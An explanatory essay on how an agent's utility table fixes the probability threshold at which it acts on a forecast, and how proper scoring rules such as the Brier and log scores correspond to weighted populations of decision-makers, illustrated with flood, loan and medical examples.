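# How an agent's utility decides which predicted probabilities it acts on

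## A prediction, two actions and a utility

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a householder, a public agency or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what will happen. In the standard account, the agent needs a probability for each possible result and a utility, which is a number for how good the agent considers that result. For each available action, the agent multiplies each result's utility by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

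The simplest case worth studying has one event, which will either happen or not, and two actions. The agent is given a probability for the event and has to use it to choose an action. Many practical forecasting problems have this form. For instance, staff at England's Environment Agency have to decide whether to close a flood gate, put up temporary barriers or send out a warning. *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood incident management* (Dale, Ji and colleagues, 2013) develops methods for making such decisions from a forecast probability, mostly by weighing the cost of a measure against the damage it would prevent.

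### The flood example

A flood may come tomorrow. Tonight a householder can put out sandbags, which costs 20 and prevents all damage. If she doesn't put them out, she loses 100 if the flood comes and nothing otherwise.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Act (put out sandbags) | −20 | −20 |
| Do not act | −100 | 0 |

These four payoffs are her utility table, which has one number for each pair of action and outcome. Higher numbers are better, so costs are negative. For now, we can think of the numbers as pounds.

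Now a forecast arrives. Its prediction, p, is the stated probability that the flood will happen. Suppose p = 0.1. Sandbags give −20 whatever the river does. Doing nothing gives

0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10,

which is better than −20, so the sandbags stay in the shed. Suppose instead that p = 0.4. Sandbags still give −20, while doing nothing now gives

0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 0 = −40,

and she should put them out. She does this although the forecast still makes a dry day more likely than a flood.

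An agent's best response to a prediction is the action with the highest expected utility if the agent takes the prediction as true. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) write it as a function from predictions to actions. Statisticians call it the Bayes act, an older name that Grünwald and Dawid (2004) use in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*.

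The clause "if the agent takes the prediction as true" means that a best response depends only on the predicted probability and the utility table. The best response to a poor prediction may therefore be a bad action.

Whether the householder chose well depends on what she knew at the time, not on the outcome. If she leaves the sandbags in the shed at p = 0.1 and the flood comes, she is 100 worse off, but her choice was still right. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue similarly that taking an umbrella is not a mistake just because the day turns out dry. The experimenter should ask whether taking it maximised the participant's expected utility given the forecast, under a payoff rule that the participant knew.

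This example assumes that the householder's choice changes how much damage a flood does to her house but not the chance of a flood, since sandbags keep water out without affecting the river. Grünwald and Dawid make the same assumption when they suppose that Nature takes no account of the action. Without it, a single number p would not be enough, because each action would need its own probability of a flood.

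Meteorologists call the decision in a table like this the cost–loss problem. Roulston and Smith (2004), who cite a treatment of it from 1922, apply it to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. In their example, running up the hillside costs the villagers 60 dollars whether or not there is a wolf (six villagers for an hour, at 10 dollars each). Staying at home costs nothing if there is no wolf and 600 dollars if there is (three sheep at 200 dollars each). If the probability of a wolf is 0.2, staying at home costs 120 dollars on average and running costs 60, so the villagers should run, even though four out of five such alarms will be false if the boy's probabilities are sound.

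### The same prediction under other utilities

A best response is defined for any four utilities, including those in tables unlike the householder's, where one row is constant and one entry is zero. Hartline and colleagues use a simpler case, in which a person gets 1 for carrying an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it stays dry, and 0 otherwise. If the predicted probability of rain is 0.4, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 and leaving it has 0.6. The person therefore leaves the umbrella at home, although the householder went out for sandbags at the same prediction.

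Hullman and colleagues give an example in which all four payoffs differ. A participant in an imagined study decides whether to book a flight that may run late, and the experimenter pays, in dollars:

| | Delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Do not book | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Book | −1.00 | 0.50 |

At a predicted delay probability of 0.1, the traveller's expected payoff is 0.35 for booking the flight and −0.37 for not booking, so the best response is to book. At 0.4, the expected payoffs are −0.10 for booking and 0.02 for not booking, so not booking becomes the best response by a small margin.

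So a forecast of 0.4 can give one person reason to act and another reason not to, even if both accept it.

The four numbers can be hard to determine in real cases. Dale and colleagues list considerations that flood managers weigh but rarely quantify, such as practice for staff, reassurance for the public, and residents' weariness after too many false alarms. In one of their scenarios, an agency's rule is to mobilise staff three days ahead if the flood probability reaches ten per cent, and the forecast gives eight per cent. The managers might reasonably mobilise anyway, since it costs next to nothing and gives the staff some training. Dale and colleagues treat this as a justified departure from the calculation, which managers should write down for later audit. An expected-utility maximiser would say instead that if training has value, the calculation should have included it in the row for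 acting.

### Reporting a probability is also an action

The person or program that produced the 0.4 also had to choose which number to announce. Grünwald and Dawid treat quoting a probability as an act, and Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe it as a special kind of decision problem in which the decision is the quoted distribution.

What plays the part of the utility table is a scoring rule, a function that gives a reported probability a score once the outcome is known. The forecaster's table still has a column for "flood" and a column for "no flood", but it has a row for every number between 0 and 1. A best response is now the report with the highest expected score by the forecaster's own probability. Whether that report is the honest one depends on the rule:

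- A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true probability maximises the expected score.
- It is *strictly proper* if, in addition, nothing else does as well.
- It is *improper* if some other report has a higher expected score than the true probability.

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of a flood is 0.4, and write r for the number she reports.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and had its early use in meteorology, is strictly proper. In the form where higher is better, it gives her −(1 − r)² if the flood comes and −r² if it does not. The zero-one score gives her 1 if the outcome she rated more likely comes about and 0 if it does not (with a half at exactly r = 0.5), and it is proper but not strictly proper. The linear score gives her whatever probability she put on the outcome that occurred, so r after a flood and 1 − r after a dry day. It is improper. Her expected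 scores, computed in the same way as the householder's expected utilities, look like this:

| Report r | Brier | Zero-one | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 (her true probability) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the Brier score she does best by reporting 0.4, and any other report does worse. Under the zero-one score an honest report does no better or worse than a report of 0.2 or 0, because only the side of one half matters. The payoffs here are the same as in the umbrella problem, because decisions and proper scores are closely linked. Under the linear score she does best by reporting 0, which means declaring a flood impossible while believing it quite likely.

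The linear score credits forecasters with the probability they gave to what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the score's counterpart for continuous quantities is not proper, despite its intuitive appeal. A forecaster who reports 0 under the linear score has made no error. Hullman and colleagues observe that we should expect reports to depart from beliefs under a rule that is not proper, so an experimenter who uses such a rule cannot attribute the departure to bias.

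Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward that the forecaster maximises, while Dawid and Musio treat it as a penalty that she minimises. The penalty convention is more common in the recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The choice doesn't affect which report is best, and here higher scores and utilities are always better. Gneiting and Raftery tentatively credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, and trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952.

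### Calibration

Predictions are calibrated if, for every p the forecaster predicts, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases with that prediction. For example, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.3. A user who best responds to predictions treats them as probabilities in any case, and can do so safely if they know the forecaster is calibrated.

Two forecasters can both be calibrated even though one is much more useful to the householder. Suppose the river floods on one day in ten, and the first forecaster announces 0.1 every day. Her predictions are calibrated, but the householder never puts out sandbags and loses 10 a day on average. The second forecaster knows each evening whether the river will flood, and announces 1 or 0. Her predictions are also calibrated, but the householder now pays for sandbags on one day in ten, suffers no damage, and loses 2 a day on average.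 The first forecaster's predictions lack sharpness, which is Gneiting and Raftery's term for the concentration of a forecast. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts made from long-run averages are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness.

### Two roles

An agent can therefore use a probability in two roles. As a *user*, it receives someone else's prediction and picks an action, and its utility table determines its payoff. As a *forecaster*, it has its own probability and picks a report, and a scoring rule determines its payoff. The agent calculates its best response the same way in both roles, although the user chooses between two actions and the forecaster chooses from a continuum of reports.

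One person can both predict and decide, as Aesop's shepherd boy does. He judges how likely a wolf is, and by shouting or keeping quiet he also decides for the villagers whether that is likely enough to act on. Roulston and Smith see the same thing in any forecast that says only "flood" or "no flood", because whoever issues it has to assume how bad a false alarm and a missed flood would be for the people who hear it. A forecaster who gives the probability itself doesn't have to make that assumption, and each user can apply her own utilities.

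The forecaster cannot tell the user which predictions lead to action under her utility, or what changes when the utility changes. With the householder's table, she puts out no sandbags at a prediction of 0.1 but does at 0.4. Her threshold, the prediction at which she is indifferent between the two actions, lies somewhere between those values. The umbrella carrier's threshold is higher than 0.4. The four payoffs in each table are enough to calculate the threshold.

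## How the utility sets the threshold for acting

To find the householder's threshold, it helps to write the utility table in general form, with U(action, outcome) for each payoff:

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U(act, event) | U(act, no event) |
| Do not act | U(not, event) | U(not, no event) |

An agent can go wrong in two ways. It can act when the event doesn't happen (a false alarm), or fail to act when the event does happen (a miss). The loss from each mistake is the difference between the two entries in one column:

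F = U(not, no event) − U(act, no event), the loss from a false alarm,

M = U(act, event) − U(not, event), the loss from a miss.

Assume for now that F and M are both positive. Compared with not acting, acting gains M with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p. Its advantage in expected utility is therefore

pM − (1 − p)F = p(F + M) − F.

Now write D for F + M, the stakes, and t for F/D, the threshold. The advantage of acting becomes

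D(p − t).

The agent should act if p is above t and not act if p is below it. For the householder, F = 0 − (−20) = 20 and M = −20 − (−100) = 80, so D = 100 and t = 0.2. At a prediction of 0.1, the advantage of using sandbags is 100 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −10, and at 0.4 it is 20, which agrees with the earlier calculations.

The umbrella carrier loses 1 from either mistake, so the threshold is 0.5. The traveller loses 1.00 from a needless cancellation and 1.80 from booking a late flight, so the threshold is about 0.36. This is why staying off the flight was only slightly better at a probability of 0.4. Aesop's villagers lose 60 from a false alarm and 540 from a miss, so they should run at any probability above 0.1.

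Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit two medical papers by Pauker and Kassirer (1975 and 1980) with first deriving the general formula. They find the same threshold in a machine learning paper, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). In their own example, a clinician chooses between watching a patient and treating her aggressively. The clinician only needs to know whether the probability of illness is above or below the threshold.

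### What a wrong choice costs

Regret is the expected payoff an agent loses by taking the action it chose instead of the best one. Since the two actions differ by D(p − t) in expected utility, the regret of a wrong choice is

D × |p − t|,

where p is the true probability. If the householder leaves the sandbags in the shed at 0.4, her regret is 20. At 0.21 the same mistake costs her only 1. The regret is largest when the outcome is certain: 80 for doing nothing about a sure flood and 20 for sandbagging on a sure dry day. These are M and F again.

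A wrong decision loses little on average when the predicted probability is close to the threshold. Dale and colleagues describe flood managers who had a rule to mobilise at ten per cent and a forecast of eight. If ten per cent is the right threshold, mobilising anyway loses an average of two per cent of the stakes.

Dominitz and Manski scale the payoffs so that D = 1, which makes the regret from a wrong decision equal to the distance between the true probability and the threshold. They object that hypothesis tests, and methods that minimise the misclassification rate, are based on how often errors occur and not on how much utility each error loses. For the householder, whose threshold is 0.2, failing to act at 0.9 loses seventy times as much utility as failing to act at 0.21, but each adds one to a count of wrong decisions.

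### What leaves the threshold unchanged

If we multiply all four payoffs by the same positive number k, then F, M and D are all multiplied by k, and t = F/D stays the same. The householder can do her sums in pounds or in pence. (The regret changes with the unit, as any amount of money would.)

Adding an amount that depends only on the outcome also leaves D and t unchanged. F and M are differences within a column, so an amount added to both entries of a column cancels out. Suppose a flood would also ruin the householder's garden, worth 500, whether or not she puts out sandbags. The entries in her flood column become −520 and −600. A flood is now much worse for her, but M is still 80, so D and t stay the same.

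Adding an amount to a row moves the threshold. If the council pays her 5 for putting out sandbags, F falls to 15 and M rises to 85, so t falls to 0.15. In general, a payment of s for acting lowers the threshold by s/D.

A table has four payoffs. We can choose one constant for each column and one scale without affecting any decision, which leaves a single number that matters. Every table with positive F and M therefore leads to the same choices as this one:

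| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | −t |
| Do not act | −(1 − t) | 0 |

Elkan also concludes that only one degree of freedom in a two-by-two table affects the decision, although he counts two in the table itself. He counts two because he considers only rescaling the entries and adding the same constant to all four. Allowing a different constant for each column leaves only one degree of freedom.

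The difference matters for one of Elkan's examples, a cost table published with a set of German loan data. In that table, refusing a loan costs the bank 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if the applicant would have repaid. Granting the loan costs 5 if the applicant defaults and 0 if the applicant repays. Elkan objects that the two costs of refusing should be equal, because the bank has the same money after either refusal. The objection is right as accounting. He compares a group with one customer of each of these four types to a group of four customers who all borrow and repay. The bank's assets differ by 8 between the two groups, but the published table gives a difference of 6.

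A corrected table would give refusing a cost of 0 and granting a cost of 5 if the applicant would default and −1 if the applicant would repay. It differs from the published table only by a constant in the "would repay" column, so under both tables the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds one sixth. The mistake would mislead someone adding up the bank's results, but it would not change any loan decisions.

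### Ties, dominated actions and acting on low predictions

At p = t both actions are best responses, and authors break the tie differently. Dominitz and Manski choose the less invasive treatment, following the custom in hypothesis testing of keeping the null hypothesis. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain a few hours ahead, has the user act when the prediction equals the threshold. Each prediction is the share of forecasts in an ensemble in which rainfall reaches a given rate. With an ensemble of ten, every prediction is a multiple of 0.1, so a user with a threshold of 0.2 will face ties quite often. Dominitz and Manski point out that the tie-breaking rule matters when predictions may be wrong, because the true probability may then be above or below t.

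So far both F and M have been positive. The formula D(p − t) also covers other tables, provided D isn't zero. Here are some variants of the flood example:

| Decision | F | M | D | t | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbags cost 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0.2 | Act above 0.2 |
| Sandbags cost 120 | 120 | −20 | 100 | 1.2 | Never act |
| Sandbags cost 20, council pays 30 for using them | −10 | 110 | 100 | −0.1 | Always act |
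| Riverside party: gains 20 if dry, loses 80 if flooded | −20 | −80 | −100 | 0.2 | Act below 0.2 |

Sandbags at 120 cost more than the damage they prevent. Doing nothing is better whether or not the flood comes, so it dominates putting them out. With the council's payment, putting them out dominates doing nothing. In both cases the threshold lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so the householder can ignore the forecast. The householder can also ignore it if D = 0, because the advantage of acting is then −F at every prediction.

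Elkan calls the requirements that F and M be positive the "reasonableness" conditions. He observes that if only one of them fails, the agent should always choose the same action. He leaves the case where both fail to the reader. The party in the last row is an example. Since D is negative there, the advantage of acting falls as the predicted probability of a flood rises, so the householder should hold the party only if that probability is below 0.2. The regret formula then needs the absolute value of D. Lenders are in the same position when they treat "grant the loan" as the action and default as the event. This choice of labels makes little difference, because exchanging the names of the two actions makes both losses positive again.

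### The same threshold in other vocabularies

In weather forecasting, C is the cost of protection and L is the loss that protection prevents. If protection is complete, F = C and M = L − C, so D = L and

t = C/L.

A user should act when the predicted probability of a loss exceeds the cost–loss ratio, which is the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a user whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss, and who should act above a probability of 0.1. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, notes that this ratio is enough to describe a user's decision problem. Forecasters can therefore test a forecast for users with every ratio between 0 and 1 without knowing their actual costs and losses.

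The same rule applies to problems unrelated to weather. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses it to decide whether to have an answer reviewed before release. If the probability of a fault is 0.30, a review is worthwhile if it costs 0.20 of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 0.40.

A forecaster can also state an amount of rain instead of a probability, such as the 90% quantile, which rainfall has a 0.9 probability of not exceeding. If this quantile is above zero, the probability of rain is at least 0.1, so a user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 should take precautions, as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains.

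In machine learning and medicine, people more often start from the costs of the two errors: a false positive costs F and a false negative costs M. Suppose a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, so that M = rF. Then

t = F/(F + rF) = 1/(r + 1).

Bookmakers' odds lead to the same expression. If a bet wins r for each 1 staked, its expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). The householder's sandbags are like a 4 to 1 bet on a flood. She stakes 20, and if the flood comes she is 80 better off than she would have been without them. She should act when the odds of a flood, p/(1 − p), exceed 1/r.

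| r: cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm, or winnings per 1 staked | Odds at the threshold | Cost of protection per 100 of loss prevented | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 33.3 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 1/19 | 5 | 0.05 |

The ratio r differs from L/C, though the two are easy to confuse. The householder's possible damage is five times the cost of her sandbags, so L/C is 5, but r is 4 because she would have spent 20 to avoid the damage.

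In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) apply the last row to a medical case. Treating patients above a risk of 0.05 means valuing the benefit to a patient who needs treatment at 19 times the harm to one who doesn't. They also quote utilities for colorectal cancer, on a scale where a healthy, untreated person has 0. Missing the cancer has a utility of −100, treating it −11, and treating someone without it −1. So M = 89 and F = 1, and the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011.

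Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, propose that the designers of a public warning service should decide in advance how heavily to penalize misses relative to false alarms. If a miss has a relative penalty of 0.7 and a false alarm 0.3, forecasters should warn whenever the probability of the event exceeds 0.3.

### What actions reveal about utility

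We can also infer what an agent wants from what it does. Suppose we don't know the householder's payoffs, but we see her put out sandbags at a prediction of 0.25 but not at 0.15. If she takes the forecasts as true, her threshold lies between the two, so a miss is between 3 and 5.7 times as bad for her as a false alarm. More observations would narrow the range towards 4.

We couldn't tell from the forecasts a householder acts on whether she has 100 or 10,000 at stake. A shopkeeper whose sandbags cost 2,000 and whose stock would lose 10,000 acts on the same forecasts. To learn how much is at stake, we would need another kind of observation, such as how a payment for acting changes the threshold. A payment of five pounds lowers the householder's threshold from 0.2 to 0.15, but the shopkeeper's only to 0.1995.

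Norde and Voorneveld (2019), in *Feasible best-response correspondences and quadratic scoring rules*, study this inverse problem for any finite number of actions and outcomes. They start from a description of which actions an agent takes at which beliefs and ask whether any payoff table could produce it.

Some patterns fail this test, such as putting out sandbags at predictions between 0.3 and 0.6 but not at lower or higher ones. No utility table with two actions gives this pattern, because D(p − t) can change sign only once. Under the general condition in Norde and Voorneveld, a pattern is feasible exactly when each action can be assigned a point such that the agent always takes the action whose point is nearest to its belief. For the householder, we could place "do not act" at 0 and "act" at 0.4, which puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.2.

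They then describe all the tables that share a given pattern. With two actions and a threshold strictly between 0 and 1, these tables differ only by the two changes already described, adding an amount that depends only on the outcome and multiplying by a positive scale factor. This is because t fixes the ratio of F to M, so only the scale and the column constants can vary.

With three actions, an observer can infer less about the utility from behaviour. Suppose, adapting one of their examples to a yes-or-no event, that a gambler can bet on the event (winning 1 or losing 2), bet against it on the same terms, or abstain. He bets on the event when its probability is above two thirds, bets against it when the probability is below one third, and abstains in between. Doubling the winnings and losses of only the bet against the event changes none of these choices. An observer can therefore work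 out the ratio of win to loss within each bet, but not the size of one bet relative to the other.

The same reasoning applies to official thresholds. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive medication when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 0.0166. If the guideline maximises expected utility, a miss must be about 59 times as bad as needless medication, whether or not the panel discussed that ratio.

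A performance measure can also imply a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm that nobody chose. Forecasters who want to maximise their expected Gerrity score, a measure used for weather warnings, should warn whenever the probability exceeds the event's frequency in the sample. For an event that occurs in one case in a hundred, this means acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Taggart and colleagues object that this could produce many false alarms, and that the threshold shifts as the number of events changes.

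### When the losses differ from case to case

A single threshold is right for everyone only if everyone has the same ratio of losses. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it 20 dollars in annoyance to the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. With fraud as the event and refusal as the action, F = 20 + 0.02x and M = 20 + x, so

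t = (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x).

The bank should refuse a 10-dollar payment if the probability of fraud is above 0.40, a 100-dollar payment above 0.15 and a 1,000-dollar payment above 0.04. A single threshold would be badly wrong for some of these payments.

Medical guidelines nevertheless tend to use one threshold for all patients. Dominitz and Manski study how to choose a prediction method and its thresholds together, which they call the prediction-threshold problem. They judge each combination by its maximum regret, which is the average regret across the population when the true probabilities are as unfavourable as possible.

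Even with perfect predictions, applying a common threshold can lead to a higher maximum regret than ignoring the predictions. Take two equally large groups of patients, each with stakes of 1, whose correct thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9. A clinician who applies a threshold of 0.5 to both groups has a maximum regret of 0.4. This occurs when the true probabilities are just below 0.5 in the first group, which she leaves untreated, and just above 0.5 in the second, which she treats. If she ignores the predictions and treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, her maximum regret is 0.1. If she uses the predictions with each group's correct threshold, it is zero.

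This result describes the worst case. If most patients in both groups had probabilities near 0 or 1, the common threshold would lead to few mistakes, and ignoring the predictions would be worse. With correct predictions, separate thresholds are never worse than a common one, however the probabilities are distributed.

Dominitz and Manski note that an organisation that must keep a common threshold could in principle shift each patient's prediction by the gap between that threshold and the patient's own. Every decision would then be right, but the shifted numbers would no longer be probabilities of illness. Public warnings can't be adjusted this way, because people with very different losses all hear the same siren. Taggart and colleagues accept that no single warning rule can maximise the benefit to every user.

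### When acting changes the probability

Sandbags don't affect the river, and Dominitz and Manski likewise assume that treatment affects how severe an illness is without affecting whether the patient has it. Suppose instead that the householder can pay 20 to clear a blocked drain. This makes a flood less likely, but does nothing to reduce the damage if one comes:

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
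| Clear the drain | −120 | −20 |
| Do not clear it | −100 | 0 |

The householder should clear the drain if doing so lowers the chance of a flood enough, even though not clearing it is better by 20 in both columns and so dominates clearing by the earlier reasoning. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.4 if she leaves the drain and 0.1 if she clears it. Her expected utility is then −40 for leaving it and −20 + 0.1 × (−100) = −30 for clearing it, so she should clear it. If clearing lowers the chance only to 0.3, her expected utility from clearing is −50, and she should leave it.

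The prediction for an uncleared drain is 0.4 in both cases. She also needs a prediction for a cleared drain, and should clear it if the two differ by more than 0.2. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, likewise gives each option its own prediction and utilities. He shows that if both sets of predictions match the number of events among cases with equal utility, the policy with the higher expected total utility also has the higher actual total.

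## Decisions as proper scoring rules

Suppose the householder decides to score her forecaster by her own results. She receives a prediction p, takes her best response to it, waits for the weather, and gives the forecaster a score equal to her payoff. If we write a(p) for her best response, the score is

S(p, outcome) = U(a(p), outcome).

This is the induced scoring rule of her decision problem. Under it, a prediction earns the utility of the action it leads the agent to take. In the flood example there are only two possible rows:

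| Prediction | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 (no sandbags) | −100 | 0 |
| Above 0.2 (sandbags) | −20 | −20 |

At exactly 0.2 the score depends on how she breaks the tie.

An induced scoring rule is always proper. The proof takes three lines, with q for the forecaster's true probability:

1. The expected score of a report p is the expected utility, at probability q, of the action a(p).
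2. By the definition of a best response, no action has a higher expected utility at q than a(q).
3. So no report has a higher expected score than q.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) makes the same argument for any finite number of outcomes.

With two actions, however, the rule is never strictly proper. Predictions of 0.3 and 0.9 both lead the householder to put out sandbags, so both score −20 whether or not the flood comes. A forecaster who believes 0.3 would therefore get the same score by announcing 0.9. The zero-one score, which is the rule induced by the umbrella problem, is not strictly proper either, for the same reason.

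Exaggerating the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 doesn't harm the householder either, who makes the same decision at both. It would harm a neighbour with a threshold of 0.5, who would act on the reported 0.9 but shouldn't act when the probability is 0.3. A scoring rule that gives only the honest report the best expected score has to take into account people with other thresholds, such as this neighbour.

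### The best attainable payoff

If the prediction is true, the householder can expect −20 with sandbags and −100p without them. The best she can attain is

G(p) = max(−20, −100p).

This curve falls from 0 at p = 0 to −20 at the threshold, p = 0.2, where it has a kink, and stays flat from there on. It is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it. The larger of two straight lines is always convex.

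Because of the convexity, better information can't lower her expected payoff. At a prediction of 0.2 she expects −20. Suppose she could find out whether the chance of a flood today is 0 or 0.4, the two being equally likely. She would expect 0 in the first case and −20 in the second, or −10 on average. She gains nothing from a refinement that stays on the flat part, such as splitting a prediction of 0.5 into 0.4 and 0.6, because she puts out sandbags either way.

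We can also read the induced scores off the curve. Draw the tangent at the reported p and extend it to both edges of the graph. Its height at probability 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at probability 0 is the score if it doesn't:

S(p, event) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p),

S(p, no event) = G(p) − pG′(p).

Below 0.2 the tangent is the line −100p, which gives −100 after a flood and 0 after a dry day. Above 0.2 it is flat at −20, which gives −20 in both cases. At the kink, the tangent can have any slope between −100 and 0. A slope of −50 gives −60 after a flood and −10 after a dry day, the same as the householder's average payoffs if she chose between her two actions by tossing a coin.

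*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) uses this construction, taken from Savage (1971), for strictly proper rules. When the true probability is q, a report of p has an expected score equal to the height of p's tangent at q. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report has a higher expected score than q. The gap between the curve and the tangent at q is the expected score lost by misreporting. If the true probability is 0.4 and the forecaster reports 0.1, the tangent is at −40 and the curve at −20, so the householder's regret for leaving the sandbags in the shed is 20.

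### From a scoring rule back to a decision

The construction also works in reverse. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) states the general result in terms of penalties. In terms of rewards, an honest forecaster's expected score under any proper rule is a convex function of the probability, and every convex function on the range from 0 to 1 comes from some proper rule. The Brier score, for example, comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p), whose slope is 2p − 1. The tangent formulas then give a score of −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't.

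To turn a proper rule into a decision problem, we can make each possible report an action and let its score be its utility. Honesty is then a best response, because the rule is proper, and the agent's payoff is the score. So every proper scoring rule is the payoff of some decision problem, under three conditions:

- The problem may have infinitely many actions.
- If several reports tie, the agent chooses the honest one.
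- The utility may have to be minus infinity in places. The log score, which gives the logarithm of the probability reported for what happened, needs this for a forecaster who reports 0 before an event that then happens.

If a decision problem has finitely many actions, its curve consists of finitely many straight pieces, and the forecaster can move the report along any one piece without changing the expected score. Strict propriety requires a curve with no straight pieces, and therefore a continuum of actions.

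### Many users with different thresholds

This converse is correct but somewhat trivial, since the "decision" it produces is just the choice of a report. In a more useful version, every decision has two actions, and the decisions differ from user to user.

Suppose everyone in a population hears the same prediction p but people have different thresholds t for acting, and each person's payoffs are scaled so that the stakes are 1. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act (a miss) and loses 1 − t. If it doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below p has acted for nothing (a false alarm) and loses t.

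Now spread the users evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and add up their losses:

event: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = ½(1 − p)²,

no event: ∫₀ᵖ t dt = ½p².

These are half the Brier penalties. The squared error in the Brier score therefore has a practical meaning. It is twice the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

With a weight w(t) on each threshold, the losses become ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t)w(t) dt and ∫₀ᵖ t·w(t) dt. If w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the first integral is ∫ₚ¹ dt/t = −ln p and the second is ∫₀ᵖ dt/(1 − t) = −ln(1 − p), which are the penalties of the log score.

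The sum is proper for any nonnegative weights because each user's induced rule is proper. It is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight. If a forecaster believes q but reports p, the report misleads exactly the users whose thresholds lie between p and q, and a misled user with threshold t has a regret of |q − t|. Every misreport therefore produces some regret in the total. With equal weights the total is ½(q − p)², so announcing 0.9 while believing 0.3 produces a regret of 0.18, although it produced none under the householder's own rule.

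Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, trace the result to two older papers. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) started from the two halves of a rule, f₁(p) for the score after an event and f₂(p) for the score after none. If honesty is to be optimal, a small change in the report must bring no gain at the true probability:

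p·f₁′(p) + (1 − p)·f₂′(p) = 0.

The payments after an event and after no event therefore determine each other up to a constant. If a designer wants to pay p after an event, as the linear score does, the payment after no event has to be p + ln(1 − p), up to a constant, rather than 1 − p. Schervish (1989) showed that proper rules are weighted averages of the utilities of people with different thresholds. The weight on threshold t is f₁′(t)/(1 − t), where f₁ is the payment after an event.

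The weights also appear in the second derivative of the curve G, which Che and colleagues describe as the density of decision problems with a threshold near p. For the householder's curve, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.2, where the slope jumps from −100 to 0. The size of this jump, 100, is the amount she has at stake. A weight therefore combines how many users have a threshold with how much they have at stake. A shopkeeper with the same threshold and 10,000 at stake counts as much as a hundred householders.

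This decomposition works only for events with few outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues build all proper rules for yes-or-no events from V-shaped rules, whose curves have a single kink. They prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of building blocks with finitely many parameters is enough to build every proper rule.

### What each weighting assumes about users

Anyone who evaluates forecasts with a proper scoring rule has thereby taken a view about who uses them. Elliott and colleagues tabulate the weights behind several rules, including one that they build to favour low thresholds:

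| Rule | After an event | After no event | Weight on threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Brier | −½(1 − p)² | −½p² | 1 |
| Log | ln p | ln(1 − p) | 1/(t(1 − t)) |
| Spherical | p/√(1 − 2p + 2p²) | (1 − p)/√(1 − 2p + 2p²) | (1 − 2t + 2t²)^(−3/2) |
| Low-threshold | ln p − p + 1 | −p | 1/t |

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so half of its weight goes to thresholds above 0.5, which belong to users for whom a false alarm is worse than a miss. It gives users for whom a miss is 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm about five times the weight of users for whom it is 10 to 100 times as bad. The log score gives these two groups equal weight because its weights are even on the scale of log odds. This makes it better suited to forecasts of rare disasters, but its weights near 0 and 1 add up to infinity, so a single confident error can dominate a forecaster's average score. The spherical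 score puts the most weight on thresholds near 0.5.

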